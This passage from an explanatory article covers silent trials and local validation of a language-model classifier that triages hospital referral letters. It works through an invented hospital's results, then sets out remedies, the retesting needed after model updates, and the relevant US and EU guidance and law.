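No standard specifies how long a silent trial should last or what it should measure. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which looked at models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate, silent evaluations lasted between two weeks and ten months, averaging 4.4 months. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announces a review, led by the university's researchers,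 that found huge variation in how silent trials are conducted and a lack of clear guidance.

Specialists at the invented hospital read every letter before booking an appointment, so their decisions provide reference labels with no extra work. They can't see the model's answers, so those answers can't influence them. These are the results after three months.

| | Letters | Labelled correctly | Share correct (95% interval) | Required lower limit | Result |
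|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3,260 | 3,160 | 97% (96% to 97%) | None | |
| Urgent | 500 | 450 | 90% (87% to 92%) | 80% | Pass |
| Suspected cancer | 200 | 148 | 74% (68% to 80%) | 85% | Fail |
| Same-day care | 40 | 39 | 98% (87% to 100%) | 90% | Undecided |
| All letters | 4,000 | 3,797 | 95% (94% to 96%) | 90% | Pass |

The model misses 52 of the 200 suspected cancers, and even the upper end of the interval is below 85%, so labelling more letters would not make the model pass. Overall accuracy is still well above the requirement because four-fifths of the letters are routine.

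For same-day care, by contrast, the model may well be good enough, but 40 letters are too few to show it. If another three months bring 40 more such letters, the model can miss at most one of them and still pass. The hospital should decide in advance when the trial will end, because checking after every letter until the model passes would make passing too easy.

The model may have failed here because most family doctors write referrals in their own words. They might write, for example, that a man "has gone off meat and his belt is on a new hole". At the other five hospitals, nearly all family doctors use a standard referral form with a list of warning signs. Here, the model found 78 of the 80 suspected cancers referred on the standard form but only 70 of the 120 referred in ordinary letters. Testing on the held-out hospitals could not have shown this problem because their family doctors also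 used the form.

### What the hospital can do next

The hospital cannot use the model only for the categories in which it did well and leave suspected cancer to the nurses, because nobody knows a letter's true category in advance. It can only choose which of the model's labels to trust. The model labelled 3,237 letters as routine, and 98% of those labels were right, but 37 of the letters concerned a suspected cancer. If nurses read only the remaining 763 letters, they could find at most 163 of the 200 suspected cancers, or 82%.

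Trusting the "suspected cancer" label is much safer. The model gave it to 191 letters, 148 of them correctly. The hospital could send these letters straight to the cancer clinic and have nurses read all the others. If the nurses recognised 85% of the 52 suspected cancers that the model missed, about 96% of patients with a suspected cancer would get a prompt appointment. The real figure would probably be lower, because letters that are hard for the model may be hard for nurses too. The hospital would save very little work, but fewer patients would wait too long.

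Each choice changes what the hospital would actually be using, so each needs its own test.

| Choice | New test |
|---|---|
| Act only on the "suspected cancer" label, with nurses reading all other letters | A trial of the model and the nurses together, because nurses may read less carefully if they think the model has found the cancers |
| Use the model only for letters on the standard form | New letters on the form, because staff picked this group after seeing the results |
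| Add the missing warning signs to the prompt | New letters of all four kinds, because a change that helps with one category can harm another |
| Train a model on local letters | Later letters about patients who do not appear in the training data |
| Do not deploy | None, though the nurses will go on missing about 15% of suspected cancers |

If the other five hospitals are to share an adapted prompt, they also need to check that it still works for them.

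### Does local adaptation close the gap?

Local adaptation raised scores in several studies, but few studies show whether it made performance more equal between sites. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

Training on local records has produced the largest gains, as with the orthopaedic notes from Pakistan (2026), though the gain over a current zero-shot model would probably be smaller. A locally trained model still needs testing before it is used elsewhere, since the model trained on one Chinese hospital's online enquiries did worse on the national website.

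Changing the prompt has less consistent results. In the 2025 study by Sakib and colleagues, a warning in the prompt reduced false reports of drug use but hardly narrowed the gap between drinkers and others. At Massachusetts General Hospital, a simpler prompt improved classification of one radiology finding and worsened it for another.

The most useful evidence for the invented hospital would be a study that found a zero-shot classifier failing at one site, adapted it, and then tested it on new records from the same site. The researchers who worked on infants' kidneys did this successfully with their model, but nobody appears to have published such a study of a zero-shot language model. The hospital therefore has good reason to try a better prompt, but not to assume it will work.

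### Why a new model version restarts the test

A new version of the model is a different classifier, even if the prompt stays the same, so the old test result no longer applies. Successive versions may differ less than the two GPT-5.4 models Murin compared, but a version that is better on average can still be worse in one critical category.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) argues that validation has to be continuous because providers release new versions, organisations adjust prompts, and the documents a system uses change. A provider could easily replace the model before a silent trial of average length ends. A hospital can reduce this problem by negotiating a contract that fixes the version for a stated period and requires notice of any change.

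Repeating the test takes less work than running it for the first time, because the pass criteria still apply and the hospital can run the new version on the 4,000 stored letters as soon as it is available. If the new version found 36 of the 40 same-day letters instead of 39, staff could read the letters that only the old version had found before anyone relied on the new one. The hospital can then run a short silent trial to confirm that the new version also works on live letters. The stored letters become less useful each time someone adjusts the prompt to correct the model's errors on them, so the hospital needs to keep adding new ones.

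### What guidelines and laws require

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting medical studies of language models. Several of its items help readers judge whether a result will transfer to another site. Researchers should report which data they used to develop the prompts, the model's name and version, and, for closed models, the date they ran it. They should also describe the records from each data source or setting, including the sample size. But the item on performance requires only results on the measures chosen in advance and doesn't mention sites, so a study of ten hospitals can satisfy the checklist with a single pooled score.

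Researchers don't always report even the items on the checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies on kidney medicine and found that many left out details of their prompts. Few addressed bias or the setting in which a hospital would use the model.

The most specific US advice on local testing is in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, released in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. It advises hospitals to find out whether developers tested a tool on the populations the hospitals serve, and to make sure that someone has tuned or tested it on local data. It also advises them to ask vendors whether they are willing to validate the tool on a representative local sample,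 and to arrange to be told about updates that might require retesting. The guidance sets no minimum scores or sample sizes.

This advice is not compulsory. The Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation when Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) reviewed it in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, though the three reviewers expected courts to consider it in negligence cases. Digital Health Insights (2026) reported that a voluntary certification followed in June 2026. It covers a hospital's governance and monitoring but, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital may therefore still be using a classifier that fails in one category.

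The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some AI software. Palmieri and colleagues explain that the agency has focused its enforcement on automated tools that work without a physician's involvement, leaving hospitals to oversee many of the others. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use, including how to detect a decline, but this request does not require testing at each site.

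The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires the data used to test a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative and take account of the geographical and other characteristics of the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a minimum score or requires separate results for each site.

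These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, which could make it easier to break down results by characteristics such as ethnicity.

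### Must every hospital test for itself?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI, such as models of readmission risk, report some local testing, according to a national survey analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025).

| Hospitals that evaluated all or most of their predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
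|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |

Large, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to test. The figures don't cover language models in general, and they don't show whether a hospital examined each important category or only an average. About half of the hospitals invited in 2024 responded. Those that take testing seriously may have been more willing to respond, though the researchers weighted the results to correct for differences in size and type.

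Supporters of local testing want every site to validate a model on its own patients and repeat the validation regularly. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents an international collaboration on AI trials that promotes local evaluation. The case for local testing is strong where performance varies as much between sites as GPT-5's did on maternal deaths. A model that passes once may fail later, when the patients, the forms or the model change.

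Palmieri and colleagues object that many hospitals can't do this work. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and an independent audit may be beyond their expertise and budget. Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list limited IT, small compliance teams and weak bargaining power with vendors among the centres' difficulties. Palmieri and colleagues also think it is wasteful for thousands of organisations to repeat the same tests. They argue that hospitals can rely on state licensing agencies instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but that no such agency exists for AI.

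Small hospitals also receive too few relevant letters to test a model quickly, and more money can't fix that. If a hospital receives 300 referral letters a month and 5% concern a suspected cancer, it gets 15 such letters a month. Collecting the 200 in the example would take more than a year, and by then the model would probably have changed.

CHAI has suggested a shared network of private laboratories that would test AI tools for hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Biden administration favoured this approach, while the Trump administration opposes it. The concern is that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. A public body could avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but it would need money and staff, and the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover all health care AI.

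A shared testing laboratory could do most of the work by comparing models, writing the prompt and publishing results for each held-out site, which no small hospital could do alone. But it could not know that a particular hospital's family doctors don't use the standard form. The comparison with medical licences is weak on this point, because a newly hired doctor can ask colleagues about an unfamiliar form, while a classifier returns a label without checking.

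A small local check can make up for part of this. It usually catches a large drop in sensitivity, though it often misses a moderate one. Suppose a hospital labels 20 suspected cancers and rejects the model if it finds 14 or fewer. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this check only about 1% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 50% would fail it 98% of the time. But a model with a sensitivity of 74%, as in the example, would fail only 42% of the time.

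Ten small hospitals could do better by running a silent trial together. In about six weeks they would collect 200 suspected cancers, enough for a reasonably precise overall figure, and each hospital would have about 20 of its own for a local check. This works best if their letters and labelling rules are similar. The hospitals would have to publish the ten separate counts as well as the total.
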